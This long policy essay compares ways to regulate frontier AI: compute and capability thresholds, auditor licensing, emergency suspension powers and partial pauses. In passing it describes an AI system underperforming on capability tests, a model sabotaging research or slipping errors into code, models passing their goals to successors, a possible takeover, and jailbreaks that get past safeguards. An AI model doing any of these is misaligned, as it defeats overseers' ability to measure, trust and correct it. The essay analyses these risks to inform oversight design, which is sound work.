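Alder is an established American company with $8 billion in revenue, and it spends $3 billion a year on AI research. Its best model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Birch, a new American laboratory, has $40 million in revenue but spends $1.5 billion of its investors' money on research, and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Cedar is a foreign laboratory with $20 million in revenue and a research budget of $200 million. Its model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and anyone can download it. All three offer their models in Europe and California, and none has a rich parent company.

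| Developer | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | $1 billion research test | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Presumed systemic risk | No duties | Covered | Run banned |
| Birch | Presumed systemic risk | Lighter duties | Covered | Run banned |
| Cedar | Basic duties only | No duties | Not covered | Run banned |

California's law does not apply to Alder at all, despite the company's $8 billion in revenue, because the revenue test covers only companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

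Birch is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It does not have to publish a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, or send the state regular reports on the risks of using its models internally. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, describes the law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation as applying to large frontier developers. Birch could apparently ignore its lighter duties without facing that penalty, even though it has the most compute of the three.

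For now, Cedar isn't covered by California's law, and in the EU it has only the basic duties that apply to every general-purpose model, such as publishing a summary of the training content. The EU's threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. The European Commission may designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, and Alder and Birch may argue that their models are exceptions. If Cedar trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, it would have the same duties in California as Birch, because SB 53 isn't limited to companies based in the state. Those duties could be harder to enforce against a foreign laboratory.

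New York uses the same numerical thresholds as California, and they would produce the same results for models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Gluck notes that New York also exempts universities' academic research.

### How a fixed number ages

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor f each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

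t = log 10 / log f

At threefold a year, what took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^25 after about 2.1 years. At sixfold, it takes about 1.3 years.

The threefold rate comes from a study by Ho and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI and elsewhere, which MIRI cites. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months. Across that interval, a tenfold fall could take 1.4 to 3.9 years. Their data end in 2023, before models like o1 existed, and MIRI says that newer data seem to show a much faster fall. A sixfold rate is reasonable for testing a draft law, but it is slightly outside their published range.

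Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025. If the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold a year, then by December 2026 a company could match the 10^26 FLOP models of autumn 2025 with about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If it falls sixfold a year, the company would need about 1.2 × 10^25. The law would still not apply to Alder's model, even though it would already be better than the models the legislature had in mind.

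A fixed threshold can also become too low. The leading companies' models now take about 10^27, and as companies buy more chips, more of those well behind the leaders cross 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that regulators will then spend their limited time on the wrong companies. Legislators should therefore lower the threshold every year if they want the law to keep covering models with a given dangerous ability, and raise it every year if they want to cover only the leading companies.

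MIRI's proposed treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, to keep its compute limit from becoming outdated. Inspectors would check that approved training runs use only methods that existed before the treaty. Very few legislators have proposed anything like that. Without this restriction, even MIRI's limit would become looser over time. MIRI imagines the treaty taking effect in one or two years. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after two years a 10^24 FLOP training run would achieve as much as a 9 × 10^24 FLOP run does today.

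### Who may change the number

Bommasani and colleagues recommended letting policymakers change a threshold's unit of measurement as well as its number. The EU and California both provide for revising thresholds, but they give the final decision to different people.

In the EU, the Commission can change the 10^25 figure without going through the full legislative process again. It does this by a delegated act, a regulation adopted under powers in the original law. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the change by objecting within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

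California's Department of Technology cannot change the statute's definitions itself. It must review them every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and send recommendations to the Legislature, which can ignore them. Its recommendations must keep "frontier model" aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Leading models are trained with 10^27 operations, so this requirement implies raising the compute threshold. The department must also follow any federal definition consistent with the law's purposes, and favour tests that outsiders can verify and companies can apply before training begins.

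New York gives its regulators direct power to make rules, which Gluck treats as one of the main differences from California. It is less clear that a power to implement the law includes a power to replace the numerical threshold it sets.

All of these arrangements defer part of the dispute to whoever later reviews the threshold. Someone who expects a catastrophe and someone who doesn't can both vote for a 10^26 threshold today, each expecting the reviewer to move it in the direction they favor. California's law may leave the kind of gap that Ginsburg and Dixon found in constitutions, because it requires somebody to give advice but doesn't require anyone to act on it.

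Drafters could settle more of the question by writing into the law a threshold that falls by a fixed factor each year, but they would have to agree on the factor. After four years, a 10^26 threshold would fall to 1.2 × 10^24 if divided by three each year, but to 7.7 × 10^22 if divided by six. Sixteen H100s could complete a training run of the smaller size in about eight weeks, so a mistake about the rate could bring a university department under a law meant for the world's largest companies.

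### Measured capability

A threshold based on what a model can do would not need a schedule. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines capability thresholds in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) as specific abilities at which a model may pose unacceptable risks without precautions. The Forum says thresholds for risk itself would be more direct, but would need better ways to estimate risk and agreement on difficult trade-offs.

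Like other if-then rules, capability thresholds should appeal to people who are sceptical of AI risk, but they offer less to those who fear what a model might do during training, before anyone has tested it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if a dangerous test result brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to run the test. This is a good argument for using compute or money to decide who must test, and capability only to decide what happens after the test.

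SB 53 does roughly that, but it lets each large developer define its own capability thresholds. Those definitions are mostly qualitative. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026; a different Ball) reproduces the wording used by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. None of the thresholds for cyberattacks or biological weapons includes a number that would show when a model has crossed it. For example, Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on "sufficient uplift" and harm at "severe scale". The law does little to make such phrases more precise. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's code of practice requires "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, and that experts have no agreed definition either.

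Two models released in April 2026 show how much a policy's wording can matter. The UK's AI Security Institute uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network to test what AI models can do without human help. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two out of ten attempts. OpenAI classified the model as "High" risk and introduced extra safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in six out of ten attempts, but the result triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy. An earlier version of that policy had put off setting a cyber threshold, and a later version dropped the subject without setting one.

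### A common floor

Anterola and colleagues want a minimum threshold that applies to every company, with a shared way of measuring it. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they start from expected harm:

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempted attacks in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the damage from a success. They calculate this for each type of attack with and without AI, and add up the differences. They then adjust the total for how the company releases the model. Public access counts as 1 and restricted access as less, while a model that anyone can download may count as more.

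Public access to a model like Mythos Preview would cause about $68 billion in extra damage a year, according to the cyber calculation. Getting that below $1 billion would mean cutting criminals' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what public release would give them. These figures are only illustrative, as the paper says repeatedly. They rest largely on the paper's own guesses, and about 73 percent of the damage comes from phishing and other crude attacks, for which the calculation leaves out the help AI gives defenders. The comparison with state law is also loose, because the $1 billion in SB 53 refers to a single incident rather than a year's total.

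The proposed floor does not depend on the dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once it can complete the 32-step attack at all within 100 million tokens, which no model had done before 2026. To keep one lucky attempt from deciding the matter, the proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the model's success rate (the Clopper–Pearson interval) to be above zero. But a single success is enough to put the lower end above zero, so this requirement has no effect.

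The number of attempts therefore matters. A model with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt has a 60 percent chance of failing all ten attempts in a short test, but only an 8 percent chance of failing all fifty in a longer one. The token limit also matters, since models do better with more tokens and the gains show no sign of levelling off. A company could agree to the floor in principle and then argue for a test with few attempts and a low token limit. Because the leading models have already crossed this floor, Anterola and colleagues suggest higher ones, including one for breaking into well-defended targets without human help.

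They found no defensible floor for biological weapons. The companies' wording is fairly similar at the lower level, where each describes helping people with limited skills or resources, but the evidence is inadequate. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that researchers can't check a model of such attacks against real cases, and no available test combines coverage of the whole process, outside validation and room for AI models to improve. The closest to such a test is a set of trials in which Anthropic measured how much its models improved experts' written plans. Claude Opus 4 improved their scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of two that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, so the differences may be due to chance.

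Automated AI research has no single route to harm, so Anterola and colleagues base its threshold on the speed of progress instead. Anthropic's threshold is twice the normal rate, which they take to mean twice the rate for a year. OpenAI's is five times the 2024 rate for "several months". If r is the normal yearly rate, Anthropic's threshold amounts to (2r − r) × 1 = r of extra progress. OpenAI's amounts to (5r − r) × m/12 after m months, which also equals r when m is three. They therefore propose a common threshold of five times the normal rate for at least three months.

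They test it on Mythos Preview, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's best score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or about 43.6 points a year, compared with an earlier trend of 16.4 points a year. That is 2.7 times the earlier rate, so the model stays well below the threshold. The rate did more than double, but for less than a year, and the index can't show how much of the acceleration came from AI doing the research.

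The two company thresholds are equivalent only for those exact periods. A company that progressed at four times the normal rate for a year would gain three extra years of progress, three times what either threshold implies, without ever triggering the common one. Someone who expects a fast but steady acceleration should ask for a limit on total extra progress instead. The proposed test also relies on release dates, so a company could slow its apparent progress by holding a model back. Anterola and colleagues accept that outside auditors may be needed to prevent this.

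No regulator can yet impose any of these minimums. Under SB 53, California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, but not for setting weaker thresholds than its competitors do.

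## Choosing who must be licensed, and for what

After deciding which companies to cover, a legislature has to decide which of their activities need a licence. Two proposals from 2023 shaped this debate. Researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks suggested that governments might have to license the wide release of frontier models, and perhaps their development. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities and warned that it could be excessive for the models of the time. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework under which an independent body would license the makers of models like GPT-4. A company would keep its licence only if it tested models before release, managed their risks and reported accidents. Congress never enacted the framework, and negotiators have since moved towards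 weaker substitutes.

### The parts of a licence

A licence can apply to a company, a training run, a release, or a company's own use of its model. Governments license banks as companies, roughly as Blumenthal and Hawley proposed for AI developers, and approve drugs one product at a time, before sale. Some rules apply earlier than that. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate even for test flights, and most laboratories that merely possess certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, vet their staff and accept inspections.

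Which activities should require a licence depends on the danger being addressed. A release licence deals with customers who might misuse a model, but not with spies who steal it before release or a company that uses it for AI research and never sells it. Someone who mainly fears loss of control will therefore want the licence to cover training or internal use, while someone who mainly fears terrorists misusing a chatbot may accept a check before release.

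The regulator also needs evidence, and the easiest to get is the company's own description of its safety measures. An outsider can check whether the company took these measures, or make the harder judgement of whether they are good enough. The government can also test the model itself, using classified information that private auditors would struggle to get.

Amodei's call for compulsory outside tests dates from a June 2026 essay. *SB 813* (2026), a briefing for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the essay at length. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Amodei compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of aircraft.

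Policymakers must also decide what a company may do while it waits for a decision on its license. American drug law uses two defaults. A company may start testing a new drug on people thirty days after applying, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objects, but it may not sell the drug until the FDA approves it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, has a budget of $15 million, according to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way. A regulator that small would often decide late, so the default could matter more than the wording of the safety standard.

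### Licensing the auditor instead

Legislators have found it easier to license the auditors of AI companies than the companies themselves. A government-licensed private auditor of this kind is called an independent verification organisation, or IVO. The main federal proposal for licensing IVOs is in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill that Trahan is now rewriting. As introduced in July, the bill covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and sorts them by their finances over the previous three years. A "large" developer (the state laws define the term differently) has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. The Commerce Department could later raise these thresholds but not lower them, so it could not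 extend the law to cheaper models that had become dangerous.

A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, who checks only whether the company has followed its own published safety framework. A very large developer must also hire an IVO to judge whether its safety practices are adequate, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains. The IVO sees unredacted records, reports at least every six months, and reviews models the company uses internally as well as those it sells.

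One provision resembles a licence for developers, because it bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the provision gives no grounds for rejecting one that is complete and true. A company that never filed would face a fine of $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is very little for a company that has spent $1 billion on AI.

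The dispute over probability also affects the IVO's decisions. Under the FRONTIER Act, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 2 percent (20/1,000). An auditor who estimates the chance at 1 percent would pass the model, while one who estimates it at 5 percent would fail it. If the catastrophe is human extinction, the break-even probability is close to zero. Congress would be leaving private firms to settle its central disagreement, under licensing rules that the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write.

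The start date is also uncertain, because the bill sets no deadline for Commerce to license the first IVO able to take a client. Once that licence was issued, very large developers would have up to a year to hire an IVO. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late December. If the first licence followed six months later, compulsory assessments could start as late as mid-2029. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, criticises how the bill sets up the body that would do the licensing. The bill introduces the new under secretary in charge in one line of its definitions.

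Illinois will require audits of large frontier developers under SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027. The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company becomes a large frontier developer if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law's phrase "independent audit of compliance", which puts Illinois closer to the lower of the two federal tiers, since a company with a weak framework could still pass by following it faithfully. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that the auditor must know about frontier model safety and have no financial conflicts, and that the company must publish a summary and a redacted report.

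Illinois legislators kept the audit requirement but softened the bill. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a local news report, describes amendments that addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and others. They clarified who may audit and how auditors must protect company secrets, stated that private citizens can't sue under the law, and moved the effective date (presumably of the audits) from 2027 to 2028. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation.

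California has passed laws to license AI auditors, but developers don't have to hire them. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, and that AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency. The text of SB 813, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating some auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Hiring an IVO is voluntary under the law. A developer that hires one gets a modest benefit if it is sued over harm from its AI, because the audit counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

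SB 813 was more ambitious in the summer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a version with a seven-member commission that would write a minimum standard for legal compliance and an "advanced safety standard" for developers that wanted to exceed it. AI safety groups supported that version and technology trade associations opposed it. The commission and both standards were removed before the Senate approved the final text by 37 votes to 0; an earlier version had passed by 31 to 7. The final text was easier to pass unanimously because it required no AI company to give anything up.

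### A power to suspend a model

The FRONTIER Act adds an emergency power to its audits. An IVO that believes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary, who can also act without a referral, may then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, and the Secretary may skip advance notice if the danger is too close to allow it. It lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed only with a new finding. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also applies to later models trained substantially on the suspended one.

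Unlike a licence, this lets the company proceed until somebody stops it. Legislators worried about catastrophe have reason to examine the word "imminent", which the bill defines only as "present or impending". A danger that builds up over a year of automated AI research may not look imminent on any particular day.

Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes these orders as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A month earlier, the government had restricted two models by a very different route, which may explain why a safety bill would include such a limit.

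### Clearance before release, and an export ban

In early May 2026, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos raised fears about hacking, the Trump administration considered requiring companies to get government clearance before releasing some frontier models. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to the FDA's review of drugs, according to National Law Review. Meanwhile, CAISI was signing voluntary agreements with developers to test their models.

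Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but refused hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR, describes the order he signed on 2 June as a scaled-back version of that draft. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) instead calls it nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. Pompilio's account is better supported because it compares the order with a leaked text, while BGR doesn't explain its description. If Pompilio is right, officials had probably dropped compulsory clearance before they sent the order to Trump.

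The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up voluntary testing. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. One clause rules out interpreting these provisions as authorizing mandatory licensing.

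Ten days later, on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive under export control law to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It complied by shutting the models down for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, and claimed that the technique had found only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. This is Anthropic's own account, and outsiders haven't seen the evidence. The company added that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

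On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The United States had in effect required licences for one company's frontier models for eighteen days, soon after its president signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing. The disclaimer applied only to the order's own testing provisions, and the government used older export powers.

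It is still unclear what Anthropic had to show to get the export controls lifted. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added safeguards, while Sexton objects that the administration never explained its decision or what had changed. Both could be true, but neither account mentions a published test that would let a rival company learn how to avoid the same controls.

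### Third Way's alternative

Sexton argues in his memo that this episode was worse than regulation. By his account, another company found the jailbreak and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. Developers could abandon voluntary testing at any time, and it had not prevented the conflict.

Sexton would make vetting compulsory. An independent evaluator would have to assess whether each model was safe to release before its launch, and a model that failed could not go on sale. Organisations that defend critical infrastructure would get access first. Any decision to block or release a model would have a time limit and be as reversible as possible, and testing would continue after release.

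Sexton considers two candidates for the evaluator's job, CAISI and IVOs. CAISI could easily consult classified information, but it might be slow, and a president could pressure it. IVOs would be more independent of the White House, but the companies they audit would pay them, and they would have more trouble getting classified information. Sexton criticises the FRONTIER Act because it doesn't require any public or private body to decide before release whether to block a model. Whichever body does the vetting, he wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, almost seven times its current budget.

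The proposal settles one dispute by giving someone other than the developer the final decision on release. But Sexton leaves out the two details that A and B, the imaginary negotiators in the earlier example, would fight over: a pass mark, and a deadline after which a company could go ahead without an answer. He also focuses on public release, so a company could use a dangerous model internally for months before the release decision.

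### Objections to licensing

Established companies can use a licensing system against newcomers because they can afford the lawyers and employ many of the people who know enough to write the tests. Supporters of the federal bill respond that it covers only developers with very large AI budgets and leaves smaller innovators alone (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Rep. Obernolte's office). This is a good answer to the concern about cost, but it doesn't address who writes the standards. California addresses that by putting engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts in the same working groups.

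A related problem is auditors who depend on a few rich clients. California forbids IVOs to accept fees that depend on the result, but a developer that dislikes a strict auditor can hire another the next year. The FRONTIER Act would require Commerce to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified proved to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had given proper warning and the developer had ignored it. But the bill would also protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. It would be simpler for the regulator to choose each company's auditor and collect the fee.

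Officials may also use a licence to punish a company they dislike. Anthropic had already fallen out with the Department of War, and Sexton asks whether officials would have treated a jailbreak of OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 the same way. He doesn't claim to know, but says even the appearance of favouritism does harm. He responds that the White House already has an informal veto over releases, which a statute could restrain.

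How much the FRONTIER Act would restrain the Secretary depends on its procedures. The Secretary would have to state the reasons for an order, send it to Congress within three days, and justify it at a hearing if the company asked for one. But the courts could not normally review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. A provisional order could last 45 days, and Anthropic's models were unavailable for 18, so the episode could have happened under the bill without a judge reviewing it.

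Finally, the meaning of a pass is unclear. In Illinois it will mean that a company followed its own plan. In California, the state designates the auditor and must publish a disclaimer that it isn't endorsing any AI system. Under the federal bill, a pass would mean that one auditor thought the benefits greater than the risks. Sexton accepts that clearance is "an assessment, not a scientific fact", which is why he wants testing to continue afterwards. But a company without a regulator releases its model on the same poor evidence, and has a financial reason to read that evidence generously. An uncertain second opinion is still useful, provided customers and politicians don't mistake it for a guarantee. The FRONTIER Act's requirement that assessment reports describe their methods and limitations would help a little.

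### One invented model under three regimes

Alder, the invented company from the section on thresholds, has now spent $11 billion on AI over three years and trained a new model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Training ends on 1 March, and Alder's researchers start using the model the same day. The company plans to release it on 1 June. On 10 May an outside tester finds a jailbreak that makes the model give detailed help with a dangerous pathogen.

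Under a disclosure law like California's, only Alder can stop the release. The state can seek a penalty afterwards if the release broke a promise in Alder's safety framework, but there may be nothing to penalise if the framework never promised to hold back a model like this one.

If a regime like the FRONTIER Act's were fully in force, the outcome would depend on how alarmed Alder's IVO was. Suppose the IVO concludes on 10 May that Alder's safeguards are no longer adequate but that the danger isn't imminent. It must report to Alder and the Commerce Department by 17 May. Alder then has until 24 May to describe its plans, and the IVO has until 31 May to give an opinion on them. Alder can disagree with that opinion and release the model the next day. The bill leaves the question of when a company must follow its IVO's recommendations to later regulations.

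If the IVO decides instead that the danger is imminent, it must tell the Secretary by 13 May. The Secretary could then issue an order or take no action. If issued on 14 May, a provisional order could last until 28 June and a final order until 26 September.

Under prior approval, Alder applies to a regulator on 1 April and cannot release the model until the regulator approves it. The regulator can stop the release by refusing or by not answering. If the law instead copied the thirty-day rule for drug trials, Alder would have permission on 1 May unless the regulator had objected by then. That is nine days before anyone found the jailbreak, and the regulator would need a separate power to revoke the permission.

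| Regime | Who can stop the release | When an outsider can first do so | If no outsider acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | Alder | Not before release | Alder may release on 1 June |
| Licensed auditor with emergency power | Alder, or the Secretary of Commerce if the risk is imminent | As soon as the Secretary learns of the jailbreak, by 13 May if the IVO refers it | Alder may release on 1 June |
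| Prior approval | Alder or the regulator | From the start, because Alder has no permission | Alder must wait |

If the jailbreak turns out to be trivial, disclosure does Alder no harm. A provisional order that ran its full length would delay the release by 27 days, and prior approval would delay it for as long as the regulator took to be sure.

In all three versions, Alder's researchers have been using the model since 1 March. The federal bill's emergency power could interrupt them, but nobody outside the company had to agree before they began. A drafter who wants to change that has to license internal use or the training run itself, or limit how soon a company may use a new model to develop its successor.

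## Designing a partial pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The laboratories carried on. According to Inc. Russia, Altman complained that the letter missed most of the technical nuance and didn't explain where a pause was necessary. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he couldn't see what anyone would do with the extra time, because learning about dangerous AI from the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

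A law would need more detail than the letter had. It would have to specify which activity stops, which companies must stop it, what starts and ends the pause, and who checks compliance.

### Which activity stops

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and acquires its general abilities. It uses many chips for weeks or months, so anyone with access to a company's data centres can check fairly easily whether it has stopped. But researchers can still prepare for the next run during a pause. Anthropic has delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks but is continuing smaller-scale research that will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

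A halt to releases is visible to everyone, but it lets companies keep improving their models in private. A law that instead barred companies from using new models in AI research would let customers use a new model while the company's own researchers worked with an older one. This restriction addresses recursive self-improvement directly, but compliance is harder to observe because a model helping to design its successor looks much like a model doing any other programming.

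### Four options from the AI Futures Project

*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, describes four ways for the government to slow companies down. It proposes starting with the simplest, then moving to the second or third (but not both), and adopting the fourth once people know how to run it.

The simplest partial pause would require companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers. They would keep their revenue but couldn't train anything, and an auditor would only have to confirm that no chips were being used for anything else. But a company that saw the rule coming could generate a large stock of training data beforehand, and its engineers could still find cheaper ways to run models. The rule would also stop any safety research that needs a lot of computing power, which is one reason the group regards it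 as a stopgap.

The second option divides up the computing power. At least 70 percent would go to customers and at least 25 percent to safety research. That leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable, a third of what Larsen and Dean would allow. A company could cheat on the customers' share by having a friendly customer generate training data and sell it back, so the group would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

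The safety share is harder to police, because most research improves both safety and capability. The group would therefore make companies publish the code and results. A company that used this share to make its models more capable would pay for the work and then give it to its competitors. But companies might respond by keeping their best code out of safety experiments, which would make the research less useful. The group would start with a floor of 5 percent, let auditors approve exceptions to publication, and raise the floor to 25 percent if the system worked. Even then, the group assumes that safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5 percent of computing power would.

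Capping the share of a company's chips used for training doesn't limit the total computing power it can use. A company that could finish its next training run in 30 days with half its chips would need 300 days with 5 percent of them, but only 150 if it doubled its stock of chips. The AI Futures Project would adjust the shares as measured capabilities rise, which gives companies a reason to make their models do badly on the tests. The project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks, and by using AI to search the company's records for signs that it had trained the model to underperform.

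The third option is the nine-month rule described earlier, which would keep newer models out of AI research. This would delay when a model could sabotage research or pass its goals on to its successor. The public would also usually have a model before the company's researchers could use it to build the next one. To enforce the rule, auditors would have to judge whether what models were doing was AI research. If the law made an exception for safety research, companies could describe other work as safety research, and the group would drop the exception if it proved too easy to abuse. Drafters would also have to stop a company from training its nine-month-old model on the new model's answers, which could transfer much of the new model's ability without changing the old one's official age.

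The last option is to limit risk directly. Several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, would each estimate the chance that a company causes an existential catastrophe over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates and require the company to keep that average below a fixed level. Companies could go faster when they had good evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose safer designs or withdraw a model that misbehaved. By contrast, a rule based on a fixed share of computing power gains most of its extra time early on, when models are weaker and the time is less valuable.

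The AI Futures Project considers this the best regime if the government runs it well, but companies would put pressure on the assessors, and nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. The choice of assessors could also decide the result. With equal weights, one assessor who shares A's estimate of 60 percent and one who shares B's estimate of 5 percent would average 32.5 percent. Adding two more who agree with B would lower the average to about 19 percent.

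### Fourteen days, ninety days, nine months

Amodei's essay of 30 November includes a milder version of the nine-month rule among its five principles for legislation, which are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it, according to UA.News. They would also have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

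Under the speed limit, Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*), which a qualified agency could extend (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026).

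All these numbers are settings of one rule, and the example of Alder, an invented company, shows how they differ. Alder finished training its model on 1 March, and an outside tester found a fault on 10 May. Suppose this time that the fault is a tendency to slip errors into research code, rather than a jailbreak. The last column of the table gives the maximum number of times a year that a new model could help build its successor if training and everything else took no time.

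| Waiting period | Alder's researchers may use the model from | Time in use before the tester finds the fault | Most generations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 15 March | 8 weeks | 26 |
| 60 days | 30 April | 10 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 30 May | None | 4 |
| Nine months | 1 December | None | 1 |

Amodei supports a 14-day wait for a company acting alone and 60 to 90 days if its competitors have to wait too. He says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead. He argues that 14 days at least prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next one, and Anthropic may lengthen the period.

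The choice between 90 days and nine months depends partly on how much people can learn by testing a model. Amodei wants humans to have time to study a new model before it helps build another. Ninety days is enough if testing would expose a dangerous model in that time. Someone who doubts that has reason to prefer nine months, which keeps AI research well behind the frontier even when the tests find nothing.

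How long a pause should last also depends on how fast AI is likely to improve itself. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. On that estimate, 90 days is a quarter to a half of the time left before a takeover. Christiano wants a pause that lasts until alignment and security are much better, so no fixed number of days would satisfy him.

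At the other extreme, the futurist Ramez Naam calculates that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam also expects extremely rapid progress compared with other technologies. The AI Futures Project hopes the nine-month rule will win over sceptics, but Naam's forecast makes that less likely. If progress is fast for other reasons, such as more chips, a nine-month-old model is still a much worse research tool than a new one, so the rule is a heavy burden even if the sceptics are right.

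Amodei's version would let Congress require companies to wait but leave much of the debate over how long to an agency. A legislator who wants a nine-month delay could vote for 60 days and hope for extensions. One who wants no delay would worry about those extensions, so a compromise may need to set a maximum as well as a minimum.

### Who has to stop

No company wants to slow down alone, and *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out that OpenAI has written this into its own rules. Since 2025, its safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

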